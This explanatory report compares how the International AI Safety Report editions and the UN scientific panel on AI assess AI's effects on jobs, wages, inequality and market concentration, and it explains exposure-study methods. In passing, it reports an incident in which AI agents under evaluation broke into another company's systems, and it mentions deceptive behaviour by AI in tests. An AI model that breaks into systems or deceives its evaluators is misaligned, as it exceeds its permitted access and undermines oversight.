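# Jobs, wages and inequality in international assessments of AI risk

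## The assessments and the economic terms they use

Since 2024, two international groups of scientists have assessed the risks of artificial intelligence to inform governments. Both have listed effects on jobs, pay and economic power alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. One group produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Both deal mainly with general-purpose AI, models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents.

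Four economic subjects recur in the assessments. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of tasks within it, to a machine. Wages are a separate subject because people can keep their jobs but earn less or more. The AI divide can mean any of three gaps between countries: in developing AI, in using it, or in having the capacity to shape it. Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies control a market, in this case the markets for AI models and for the chips and computing power behind them.

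### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The British government started the work and runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and has final responsibility for the text.

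The International AI Safety Report has had three main editions. The Interim Report was presented at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) (the 2025 Report), came out in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the next (the 2026 Report) in February 2026. Two shorter updates appeared between the 2025 and 2026 Reports. In a press release that AAP carried as *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio described the first as a bridge to the 2026 edition. The second, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), followed in November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

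A team of independent experts writes each edition. For the 2026 Report it had more than 30 members, and outside specialists read their early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and companies and civil society organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content and adopted comments where they thought it appropriate, so a government's nominee could object to a sentence but not remove it. At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

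The nominees give the series its international standing. In presenting *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) counted advisers from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The United States had a nominee for the 2025 Report but is missing from the 2026 list, an awkward absence because the AI industry is centred there.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all commented on the 2026 Report, and each has a commercial interest in how it describes AI's effects on work. Economists also took part in the review, though they were a small minority. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose cautious estimates of AI's effect on growth are part of the literature under review, was a senior adviser to both full editions. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund advised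 on the 2025 Report. David Autor and Anton Korinek, two economists who study automation, read the 2026 Report informally.

### The UN Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. UN staff support the work, but the UN does not review or approve the findings. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

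The Panel's task is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, a remit broad enough to include economics. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, its first product, appeared on 1 July 2026 and covers seven domains, including "economic implications". The members wrote it in the three months after their first meeting, in one three-day session and more than 60 online meetings. It represents their broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point. Wider consultation with outside experts was to follow. By this account, the Preliminary Report went through less outside scrutiny than the 2026 Report did. Its economic chapter runs to about two pages, and the Panel's description of its members' fields covers core technical AI, applied AI, safety, policy and ethics but does not mention economics.

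The Panel also publishes thematic briefs between annual reports, and two have come out since July. The first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, which the Panel announced on 21 September 2026, covers an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The second came out in November and is directly relevant to the AI divide. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, countries need expertise, relevant data and working institutions as well as computing power, and access to AI alone does not ensure that they benefit. *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes the Panel as still calling the economy-wide productivity gains of the most advanced models "uncertain".

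The next annual report will go to the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum of governments and other interested parties. The meeting is scheduled for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### What a synthesis can and cannot add

Both groups review published studies, weigh them and describe where experts agree or disagree. They do not survey employers or run trials of their own, although Bengio and colleagues drew on new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2026 Report. Claims about jobs in either series are therefore only as reliable as the studies behind them.

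Public statements can blur the difference between citing findings and verifying them. When the Preliminary Report came out, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, warned that AI can displace workers and widen inequality where skills and institutions are missing. According to UN News (2026), he added that these realities were now "independently verified". That overstates the Panel's work, which was independent of governments but did not repeat the studies it cites.

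The two series share contributors and a source, so they should not be counted as separate confirmations of the same finding. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Four other people involved in the 2025 Report sit on the UN Panel: Hoda Heidari, who helped write it; Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers; and Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee. Gill, the UN's nominee for the 2025 Report, coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The Panel also cites the 2026 Report as a source.

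Neither group makes policy recommendations. The UN's wording is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", though the difference can be small. On the AI divide, for example, the Panel lists investment in local infrastructure, programmes to retain talent and computing credits for local developers as measures that may help. Both groups aim to help governments with the "evidence dilemma", their term for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Economic effects are a good example, because statistics on employment and pay appear only after employers have made their decisions.

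### Where economic effects sit

Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three categories. Malicious use means using AI to do harm deliberately, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or the development of a biological weapon. Malfunctions are cases where the system makes errors or escapes its operators' control. Economic effects belong to the third category, systemic risks, which can arise even when nobody intends harm and the system works correctly. For example, a translation program that works well and is used honestly can still end a translator's career.

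The 2025 Report defines systemic risks as broad societal risks that come from the wide deployment of AI and go beyond what any one model can do. They include risks to labour markets, the environment, privacy and copyright, as well as market concentration and the research divide between countries. The 2026 Report has a narrower scope and includes only labour markets and human autonomy under this heading. The UN Panel does not use the three categories and spreads the economic material over several chapters.

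| Subject | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and wages | Section under systemic risks | Section under systemic risks | Chapter on economic implications |
| AI divide | Section under systemic risks, on research and development | No section of its own | Section on the capacity to influence AI development |
| Market concentration | Section under systemic risks, with single points of failure | No section of its own | Section on the few developers of frontier models |

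The phrase "systemic risk" has a second meaning in European law, as Bengio's team warned readers of the 2025 Report. In the EU's AI Act of 2024, a systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market or on health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its developer then has extra duties.

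So a risk can be systemic in one sense but not the other. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon poses a systemic risk under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues would class that risk as malicious use. A small translation model far below the Act's threshold could contribute to a systemic risk in the assessments' sense if enough offices adopted it. From here on, "systemic risk" has the assessments' meaning.

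### The economic terms, in one translation office

Suppose an office has ten translators who each finish 2,000 words a day, for a total of 20,000. The office charges €0.10 a word, so it takes in €2,000 a day, and it pays each translator €140 a day. It then buys an AI tool that drafts every text. A translator who only corrects drafts finishes 4,000 words a day.

What happens to the staff now depends on the customers, because the number of translators the office needs is

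words ordered per day ÷ words per translator per day.

An office of ten people has orders for 20,000 words, and AI software doubles what each person can produce. If orders stay the same, five people can do the work and the other five lose their jobs, which is called displacement. If the office halves its price and orders double, all ten stay and each produces twice as much. This is augmentation, in which AI makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. If orders triple, the office has to hire five more people. Employment grows only if orders rise by a larger factor than output per person, and testing the software can't show whether they will, because the software is the same in all three cases.

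The tool can also create new tasks. Somebody has to maintain each client's list of approved terms, learn which mistakes the machine tends to make, and decide which texts are too risky to give it. The UN Panel points to history, noting that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 (1945 in its executive summary). That is encouraging about economies over a lifetime, but it does not show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

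An AI tool can lower pay for some workers and raise it for others in the same occupation, depending on whether it makes their skill less scarce or more productive. Suppose one translator works on hotel brochures and another on court documents, which only a sworn translator may sign. An AI translation tool lets many more people produce a passable brochure, so the going rate for brochures falls, possibly by more than the translator's speed has risen. The number of people who may sign court documents stays the same. If the fee for those documents holds, the sworn translator finishes two in the time one used to take and earns more.

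The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to owners of capital. In the office, total wages were originally €1,400 out of €2,000, or 70%. If five people leave while orders and prices stay the same, total wages fall to €700, or 35%, and the rest goes to the office's owner and the supplier of the tool. The five who stay still earn €140 a day each. Because the labour share can halve without a pay cut for anyone who keeps a job, figures on pay alone may not show a shift of income from labour to capital.

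Exposure is the degree to which AI could technically perform or assist the tasks of an occupation. If an office employs ten translators, all ten are highly exposed from the day an AI translation tool comes on the market, whether the office later cuts five of their jobs or hires five more translators. Exposure figures identify occupations to examine but do not forecast job losses. The UN Panel describes several steps between a technology and its economic results: people need access to it, firms have to build it into their work, and its use has to spread through the economy. Cost, uncertainty and resistance can delay adoption.

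If the market is so concentrated that only three companies sell a usable model, they can raise the price and take part of what the office has gained. If every office in the country runs on the same model, that model is also a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown disrupts everything that depends on it.

The AI divide includes differences in how well AI tools handle different languages. The Panel gives the example of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Tigrinya translators are safer from displacement for now, but a clinic that cannot find one can't rely on machine translation instead.

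## What the assessments said about jobs and wages, 2024 to 2026

Between May 2024 and July 2026, four assessments and one short update covered jobs and pay, and their main judgements differ a good deal. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described mass unemployment as a marginal concern among economists. Eight months later, the 2025 Report warned of "profound" effects if AI outperformed people on many complex tasks. The latest of the four, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), offers no clear conclusion.

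| Document | Headline claim | Main evidence | Disagreement among economists | Evidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | Many people could lose their jobs, but many economists expect new jobs and demand elsewhere to offset the losses | Exposure estimates; productivity experiments; less work for freelance writers and translators | Whether new jobs will keep pace with displacement; modest effects over ten years or substantial ones within five to ten | Few precise quantitative predictions |
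| 2025 Report, January 2025 | Effects "would likely be profound" if AI outperforms people on many complex tasks | The same exposure estimates; fast adoption in the US; productivity gains in real workplaces | Whether widespread automation and falling wages are possible within ten years | Long-term effects; adoption outside the US; which policies protect workers |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Overall effects "remain limited" | Studies with no discernible overall effect; one with a possible decline for young workers | None stated | None stated |
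| 2026 Report, February 2026 | No effect on overall employment so far, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers | National studies from the US and Denmark; studies of young workers; UK hiring data | Whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people; whether new kinds of work will appear | Little data linking actual AI use to jobs and pay; little on new jobs; mixed results for retraining |
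| Preliminary Report, July 2026 | Research "does not allow a clear conclusion" | A decline for young US workers; near-zero effects in Denmark; economic forecasts | Forecasts that differ by a factor of ten | Whether gains on single tasks add up across an economy; little evidence from poorer countries and informal work |

### The worst case

A few economists have modelled a future in which AI does virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people. In these models, according to the Interim Report, wages could collapse across many sectors, unemployment could become severe and far fewer people would take part in the labour force. Some demand for human work might survive because customers prefer it or because somebody has to stay in control. The report added that economists at the time considered such extreme scenarios "relatively fringe".

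The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 dropped the fringe label, but still called it "controversial" to claim that automation could eventually drive down average wages or remove most work. In the second key point of its labour section, the report warned of "profound" effects if AI outperformed people on "many complex tasks", and said many workers would then likely face job losses or lower wages. The Interim Report had described a harsher worst case in 2024, but only if AI could do virtually all knowledge tasks, which is a much higher bar.

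The 2025 Report also singled out AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little or no supervision. In the translation office example, a drafting tool still needs a person to open the client's file, check the draft against the list of approved terms and send it back. An agent that could do all of this would replace the whole workflow and would probably cost less than a tool that needs a person between steps, so competing offices would have a strong reason to adopt it quickly. The report concluded that agents could disrupt pay and the demand for skills faster than tools that need supervision, and leave governments less time to respond.

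The 2025 Report's executive summary kept the milder sentence from the 2024 Interim Report, in which "many economists expect" new jobs and rising demand elsewhere to offset the losses in part or even completely. Anyone who read only the summary would have missed the change.

In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues gave roughly equal space to two views. Some economists predict modest effects, with little change in total employment. Others argue that wages and employment would fall significantly if AI surpassed people at nearly all tasks, which is a demanding condition. The United Nations Panel places a model of full automation, in which real wages fall sharply, at the far end of its range of forecasts. It does not say how many economists take that model seriously.

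The 2024 Interim Report says in its summary that "many economists" expect new work to offset job losses, but the body of its labour section says "some". The 2026 summary also says "some". Neither edition gives a count of economists on each side, so the change from "many" to "some" between the summaries does not show that economists changed their minds.

### The first employment data

In May 2024, the evidence of actual harm mainly concerned freelancers and translators. Bengio's team reported that employment and earnings had fallen for people who sold writing, editing and proofreading online. The 2025 Report added that, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Bengio and colleagues repeated both figures in 2026 and also cited a study in which demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24%.

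Hiring on freelance platforms changes quickly because clients can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. This makes the platforms a useful early signal but a poor guide to salaried work, where notice periods, contracts and habit slow change.

The 2025 Report had very little evidence of job losses in salaried work. Of the firms that reported using AI, 27% said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment because of it, and more than half of those changes were increases. Bengio's team stressed new evidence about adoption. In a US survey, more than 24% of workers used generative AI at least once a week, and one in nine used it every day at work. The warning of "profound" effects therefore came when the data showed fast uptake and hardly any lost jobs.

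The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). The update's only paragraph on labour reports widespread but uneven adoption and "minimal" overall effects, with little change in headline figures for jobs and wages. Bengio's team cited one study in which employment was "potentially declining" for young workers in roles that use AI heavily. Other studies had found fewer jobs in occupations where AI can automate novice tasks or replace a skill such as translation. The department's list of the update's key findings covers capabilities, autonomy and deceptive behaviour in tests, but omits the result on jobs.

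The same update helps explain why the effects were small. When researchers tested AI agents in a simulated software company, the best finished only 30% of the 175 tasks, and in realistic customer service simulations the best finished fewer than 40%. AI systems of that year did not yet meet the condition attached to the word "profound". Such scores go out of date quickly. The United Nations Panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

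By February 2026, there was more than one study of young workers. Bengio and colleagues cited several in which employment fell for early-career workers in the most exposed occupations after late 2022, while it held steady or grew for older workers in the same occupations. In Britain, firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. National studies from the US and Denmark, however, found no link between AI and overall employment.

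These results can all be true, because the average change in employment across an occupation can be small even when entry to it gets much harder. For example, if an occupation has 1,000 workers, 100 of them in their early twenties, and 15 of those young people lose their jobs or never get hired, their group shrinks by 15% but the occupation shrinks by only 1.5%. If employers also take on 15 experienced workers in the same period, total employment does not change.

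The 2026 finding is also worded more strongly in the executive summary than in the main discussion. In the main discussion, national studies find "no discernible relationship" between AI and overall employment, meaning that researchers could not detect one. In the summary, this became "no effect". The summary also gives writing as an example of an exposed occupation with falling demand for early-career workers, although the writing figures in the labour section come from freelancers of any age. *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, an outside account from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, strengthened the wording further by changing "some signs of declining demand" to "some reduction in demand".

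### The UN Panel's different reading

The United Nations Panel draws a different conclusion from much the same employment results. It puts the relative decline in employment for US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations at roughly 15%, and contrasts this with Danish data showing near-zero effects on employment, hours and wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

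That may be right, but this comparison only weakly supports it. The US figure is for young people in exposed occupations, while the Panel describes the Danish result as covering workers in general. Bengio and colleagues cite a national US study that also found no overall effect. Age could therefore explain the difference between the two results as easily as country.

The Panel also warns about "AI washing" (false or exaggerated claims about what AI can do) and considers the problem acute in the current wave of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, in which case its press release is poor evidence that AI displaced workers. None of the three editions of the International AI Safety Report mentions this problem in its labour section.

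The Panel prefers to ask what happens to tasks, whether new work appears and how good the remaining jobs are, rather than count lost jobs. It considers a job good if it offers fair pay, some autonomy and a reliable path to social dignity. This approach can reveal harms that don't show up in employment figures. Suppose ten translators all keep their posts but now spend the day correcting machine drafts at a pace the software sets. Employment has not changed, but most of them would say their job has got worse. However, job quality is harder to measure than employment, so a government would find it harder to tell whether things are improving. The Panel recognises part of this problem and argues that national statistical systems need updating, with more access to data from AI developers.

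The Panel is less reserved in its summary than in its list of evidence gaps. In the summary, it writes that AI risks displacing workers, widening inequality and shifting wealth from labour to capital unless countries invest in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions. In the list, it says only that new work is not automatically available to everyone or of high quality, which leaves early-career workers "potentially exposed".

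### Wages

The assessments have been more cautious about pay throughout. In 2024 Bengio's team called the expected effect "ambiguous" and found no clear consensus about average wages. The team said wages might rise at first, while AI made people more productive, then fall as workers competed for the remaining tasks.

The Interim Report made one weak inference when it used a survey to support the idea of faster wage growth. The survey covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in seven OECD countries, and around 80% of the workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. People who do better work do not always earn more, and the figure does not account for colleagues who had lost their jobs.

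The 2025 Report explained the forces in more detail. Most of them apply in the translation office, where pay depends on demand, new tasks and how scarce a skill is. Another is economic growth, which increases demand for tasks that machines cannot do. The Report also noted that market structure and labour policy affect how much of the gain reaches workers.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added the finding that AI's effect on employment and pay in a job depends on which tasks it automates. If it automates the relatively expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment tends to grow and pay to fall. If it automates the novice tasks, the remaining work requires more skill, so pay tends to rise and employment to fall.

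In the translation office, if software always found the right legal term, people without legal training could translate court documents, and the fee would drop. If it handled only the standard paragraphs, a few well-paid experts would translate the difficult passages, and trainees would have no simple work left. The figures on early-career workers fit the second case, but that does not prove that AI caused them.

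Of the four texts, the United Nations Panel's Preliminary Report has the least on individual pay. Apart from the Danish result, it mostly covers who receives the gains and whether income shifts from workers to the owners of capital.

### What stayed and what went

All three editions of the International AI Safety Report state that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Both figures come from a single International Monetary Fund study, so their repetition adds no new support. The 2024 edition linked them to "today's" language models, and the 2025 edition linked them to "today's" systems. The figures stayed the same through two years of rapid progress in AI because nobody had recalculated them.

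The Preliminary Report's 60% is a different figure, the share of US employment in kinds of job that have emerged since 1940. The Interim Report also included it. The labour sections of both full editions omitted it, and the UN Panel later used it again.

The labour section of the 2026 Report omits three subjects that the 2025 Report covered, the first of which is gender. The 2025 Report cited an estimate that the share of jobs at risk from automation is twice as large for women as for men, and a review of ten studies in which women were 24.6% less likely than men to use generative AI. If both findings hold, women's jobs are at greater risk from the technology and women get less practice using it.

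The 2026 Report also dropped the evidence on the lasting harm of job loss. The 2025 Report said that displaced workers who found new jobs still earned 5% to 30% less for as long as 20 years, and it covered the damage to their health. The 2026 text mentions only "significant hardship" in past periods of adjustment, followed by strong wage gains for many workers in the longer term. The older edition is therefore more useful for understanding how badly displacement affects individual workers.

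The third missing subject is the monitoring of workers by software, a risk to people who keep their jobs. Employers from warehouses to call centres already use AI to assign tasks, track productivity and evaluate performance. According to studies that Bengio's team cited in 2025, these systems can raise productivity but often harm workers by watching them constantly and setting their workloads. Many employers had introduced them without testing them enough or fully understanding their effects. The team was most concerned about systems that influence hiring and dismissal.

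Nearly all of that evidence was about narrow AI, software built for one purpose. Bengio's team left open whether general-purpose AI would extend the practice, but described how it might. Older call-centre systems can count calls and measure their length. A general-purpose model that got better at combining different kinds of data could also go through an employee's emails, messages and meeting notes, and give a manager a much more detailed picture of the working day. This could increase efficiency, but also further reduce workers' autonomy.

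The 2026 Report probably dropped monitoring software because its scope was narrower. Bengio and colleagues restricted that edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and warehouse scheduling software is far from that frontier. Scope explains less convincingly why the report dropped the cost of losing a job, since displacement remained the labour section's main subject. Space may also have mattered, because the section shrank from about nine pages to five. The United Nations Panel counts worker autonomy as part of a good job, but its economic chapter does not discuss monitoring software either.

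### New evidence, new capabilities or new authors

The finding on early-career workers is the clearest case of a judgement following the evidence. In October 2025 Bengio's team had one study and wrote "potentially declining". Four months later there were several studies, and the team put the finding in the executive summary. In the same year, AI agents progressed from software tasks that take a person under ten minutes to tasks that take about half an hour. The description of the present labour market still became calmer than in January 2025, with employment data counting for more than test scores.

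The shift from "relatively fringe" to "profound" is harder to explain. New evidence on adoption and productivity appeared between the two editions, but little on job losses. Expectations about capabilities are a better explanation, since companies were investing heavily in agents and the new warning mentions agents directly. The striking test results of OpenAI's o3 model can't have been the reason, because the writers finished on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI shared those results. Bengio could only add a note at the front saying that they were relevant to labour markets, among other risks.

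The contributors changed at the same time. Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Lucia Velasco of Maastricht University joined the writing group for the 2025 Report, and Daron Acemoglu became a senior adviser. Acemoglu's estimates are cautious, so his appointment is unlikely to explain the stronger language. Manning and Velasco may have had more influence, but the contributor lists do not show who wrote which section. Nobody outside the project can separate the effect of the new writers from that of the new expectations about agents.

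All three stayed on for the 2026 Report, so its turn towards employment data did not depend on replacing them. However, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over from Daniel Privitera as lead writers, and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund no longer appears among the senior advisers.

The most likely explanation for the Preliminary Report is a change of authors and mandate. Manning, Velasco and Acemoglu are not members of the United Nations Panel, whose task covers the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. An emphasis on new work and good jobs fits that task. The Panel also had about half a year of research that came too late for the 2026 Report, including a large survey of economists and other forecasters. That survey may have made the Panel's members more reluctant to draw a conclusion about jobs, but they do not say how much weight they gave it.

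## Exposure studies: how the ILO and IMF estimate which jobs AI could affect

The claim that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies comes from an exposure study. In such a study, researchers list the tasks in each occupation, judge how much of that work AI could do or speed up, and count the people who work in high-scoring occupations. They don't need to know how any employer has used AI. The result depends heavily on what counts as a high score, so a single study of the United States can support a figure of 3%, 19%, 49% or 80% of workers.

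### From a list of tasks to a share of jobs

Suppose a country has 2,000 rent arbitrators, who settle disputes between landlords and tenants. A researcher lists their tasks: read the evidence, hear both sides, decide the case and write the ruling. People or an AI model then score each task for what AI could do, and the researcher combines the four scores into one for the occupation. If that score passes a set threshold, all 2,000 arbitrators count as exposed. In a workforce of one million, they add 0.2 percentage points to the national share of exposed workers.

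This calculation uses employment only as a headcount, so an arbitrator whose office bans AI counts the same as one who uses it all day. The main studies differ on the two choices that matter most, the threshold and the question behind the scores.

### American tasks, rated by people and by GPT-4

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) scored American jobs for exposure to language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. It used tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks. The four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, had that company's models in mind. Sam Manning later joined the writing group of the 2025 Report.

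For each task, raters decided whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. They classed a task as directly exposed if a chatbot alone could do this. Other tasks met the standard only if someone built extra software on top of the model, and the rest did not meet it.

A chatbot might well halve the time the rent arbitrator needs to write a ruling. To halve the reading time, somebody would have to build a tool that searches the city's case files. Hearing both sides and deciding the case would take as long as before. If all tasks count equally, the arbitrator's exposure is

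(directly exposed tasks + w × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks,

where w is the weight given to software that may not exist yet. With w at 0, the result is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. With w at 0.5 it is 37.5%, and with w at 1 it is 50%.

The national figures depend heavily on the weight given to extra software. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and up to 49% did when extra software received full weight. Eloundou and colleagues used the middle weight for their headline results, in which 19% of workers had at least half of their tasks exposed and about 80% had at least a tenth. They called the 50% time saving "somewhat arbitrary" and did not forecast when anyone would adopt the technology.

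The ratings are also less reliable than they look. The researchers rated many tasks themselves and hired people who already reviewed OpenAI's models, then had an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, rate the tasks too. People and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure 81% of the time. But each rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who said yes at random that often would still agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was just 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when tasks that need extra software were counted as fully exposed, and the ratings matched better for whole occupations than for single tasks.

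Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, whereas people usually expect automation to replace routine, lower-paid work. In jobs on the fourth of O\*NET's five levels of preparation, 34.5% of workers were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed, compared with none of the workers in jobs that take the least preparation.

### The ILO's stricter question

Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, score tasks from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, could do the task with no person involved. This is a much stricter test than whether AI could halve the time a task takes. For example, a model could draft an arbitrator's ruling in seconds, but the arbitrator may still have to check it.

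Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond published the first version of the index as *Generative AI and Jobs* in August 2023. It used GPT-4 to score tasks from ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. Occupations where nearly every task scored high went into an "automation" group, and those with a low average but a few high-scoring tasks went into an "augmentation" group. Between these was a large category called "the big unknown". In clerical work, 24% of tasks were highly exposed, compared with 1% to 4% in other occupational groups.

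In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the index with NASK, a Polish state research institute. Poland's occupational classification lists 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many as ISCO-08. The team surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland and asked each to rate 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group. Their ratings covered 2,861 tasks, and a panel of experts then reviewed 608 of them.

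Workers and experts often disagreed. Workers gave welding an average score of 0.43, which the experts cut to 0.05 because generative AI cannot do the physical work. The experts raised the score for drawing up a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64. The researchers then gave both scores for each task to two AI models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5, which proposed a final score. An AI system used those results as a guide to score the remaining tasks. The researchers themselves reviewed any score that had moved by more than a quarter since 2023.

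In *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*, Gmyrek and colleagues treat the 0.96 correlation between the two models' scores as a sign that the method is stable. It is weak evidence that the scores are right, because both models were given the same two human scores. Gmyrek has also put the results online in a chart that shows individual tasks, which is a more useful safeguard because anyone who thinks a task has the wrong score can look it up.

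The 2025 index sorts occupations by the average of their task scores and by the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from that average.

| Group | Average score | Condition on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4, highest exposure | 0.6 or more | Average minus spread is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 to under 0.6 | Average plus spread is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 to under 0.5 | Average plus spread is at least 0.5 |
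| Gradient 1 | Under 0.4 | Average plus spread is at least 0.5 |
| Minimal exposure | Under 0.5, and in none of the groups above | Average plus spread is more than 0.4 |
| Not exposed | All other occupations | None |

The conditions for gradient 4 exclude jobs that still have some tasks for a person. Data entry clerks, with an average of 0.70 and a spread of only 0.03, easily meet them. Translators, with an average of 0.59 and a spread of 0.11, narrowly miss both conditions and are placed in gradient 3. The rules also have a gap, because a job with an average of 0.65 and a spread of 0.2 would count as "not exposed", though no occupation on the current list falls into it.

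Now suppose the arbitrator's tasks score 0.35 for reading the evidence, 0.25 for hearing both sides, 0.25 for deciding and 0.35 for writing the ruling. The average is 0.30 and the spread is 0.05. Their sum, 0.35, is below 0.4, so the rent arbitrator is "not exposed".

If a better model raised the score for reading evidence to 0.75, the average would rise only modestly, to 0.40, and the spread would rise to about 0.21. This change in one task would move the job to gradient 2, skipping two other groups.

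### The IMF's index of abilities

The 60% figure comes from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a staff note of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Like the ILO's working papers, it gives its authors' views, not the organisation's policy. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, who authorised its distribution, later became a senior adviser to the 2025 Report.

The IMF note used an existing index, published by Felten, Raj and Seamans in 2021, instead of scoring tasks. The index compares ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, with 52 human abilities, and gives more weight to the abilities that matter most in an occupation. Jobs that depend on reading and reasoning therefore score higher than jobs that depend on strength and balance. The index does not show whether AI would help workers or take over their work.

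To separate those outcomes, the IMF team added an index of complementarity, which estimates how likely AI is to support workers in an occupation rather than replace them. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) had built the index in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* from two kinds of information in O\*NET: work contexts, such as how serious the consequences of an error are, and how much education and training a job takes. They included education and training on the theory that people with long training can more easily learn to work with AI. They chose the relevant contexts by their own judgement, reasoning, for example, that society is unlikely to let AI fly a plane or diagnose a disease without supervision.

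An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median on the exposure index, and as highly complementary if it scores above the median on the complementarity index. Suppose both medians are 0.5. A rent arbitrator reads, listens, reasons and writes all day, so the job's exposure might be 0.8. A family can lose its home because of a wrong ruling, so complementarity might be 0.7. The job would then be labelled "high exposure, high complementarity". A filing clerk's job with an exposure of 0.7 and a complementarity of 0.4 would be labelled "high exposure, low complementarity".

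The two indices can also form a single score:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (complementarity − lowest complementarity of any occupation)).

If the lowest value is 0.3, the arbitrator's adjusted exposure is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the clerk's is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The adjustment makes the arbitrator, who was initially more exposed, less exposed than the clerk. However, the 60% figure uses exposure before this adjustment.

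So the same arbitrator, with the same four tasks, gets three different results:

| Study | What the score measures | Result for the rent arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks that a language model could speed up by half | 37.5% of tasks exposed |
| ILO index of 2025 | How far generative AI could do the tasks without a person | Not exposed |
| IMF note | Overlap between AI applications and human abilities, then complementarity | High exposure, high complementarity |

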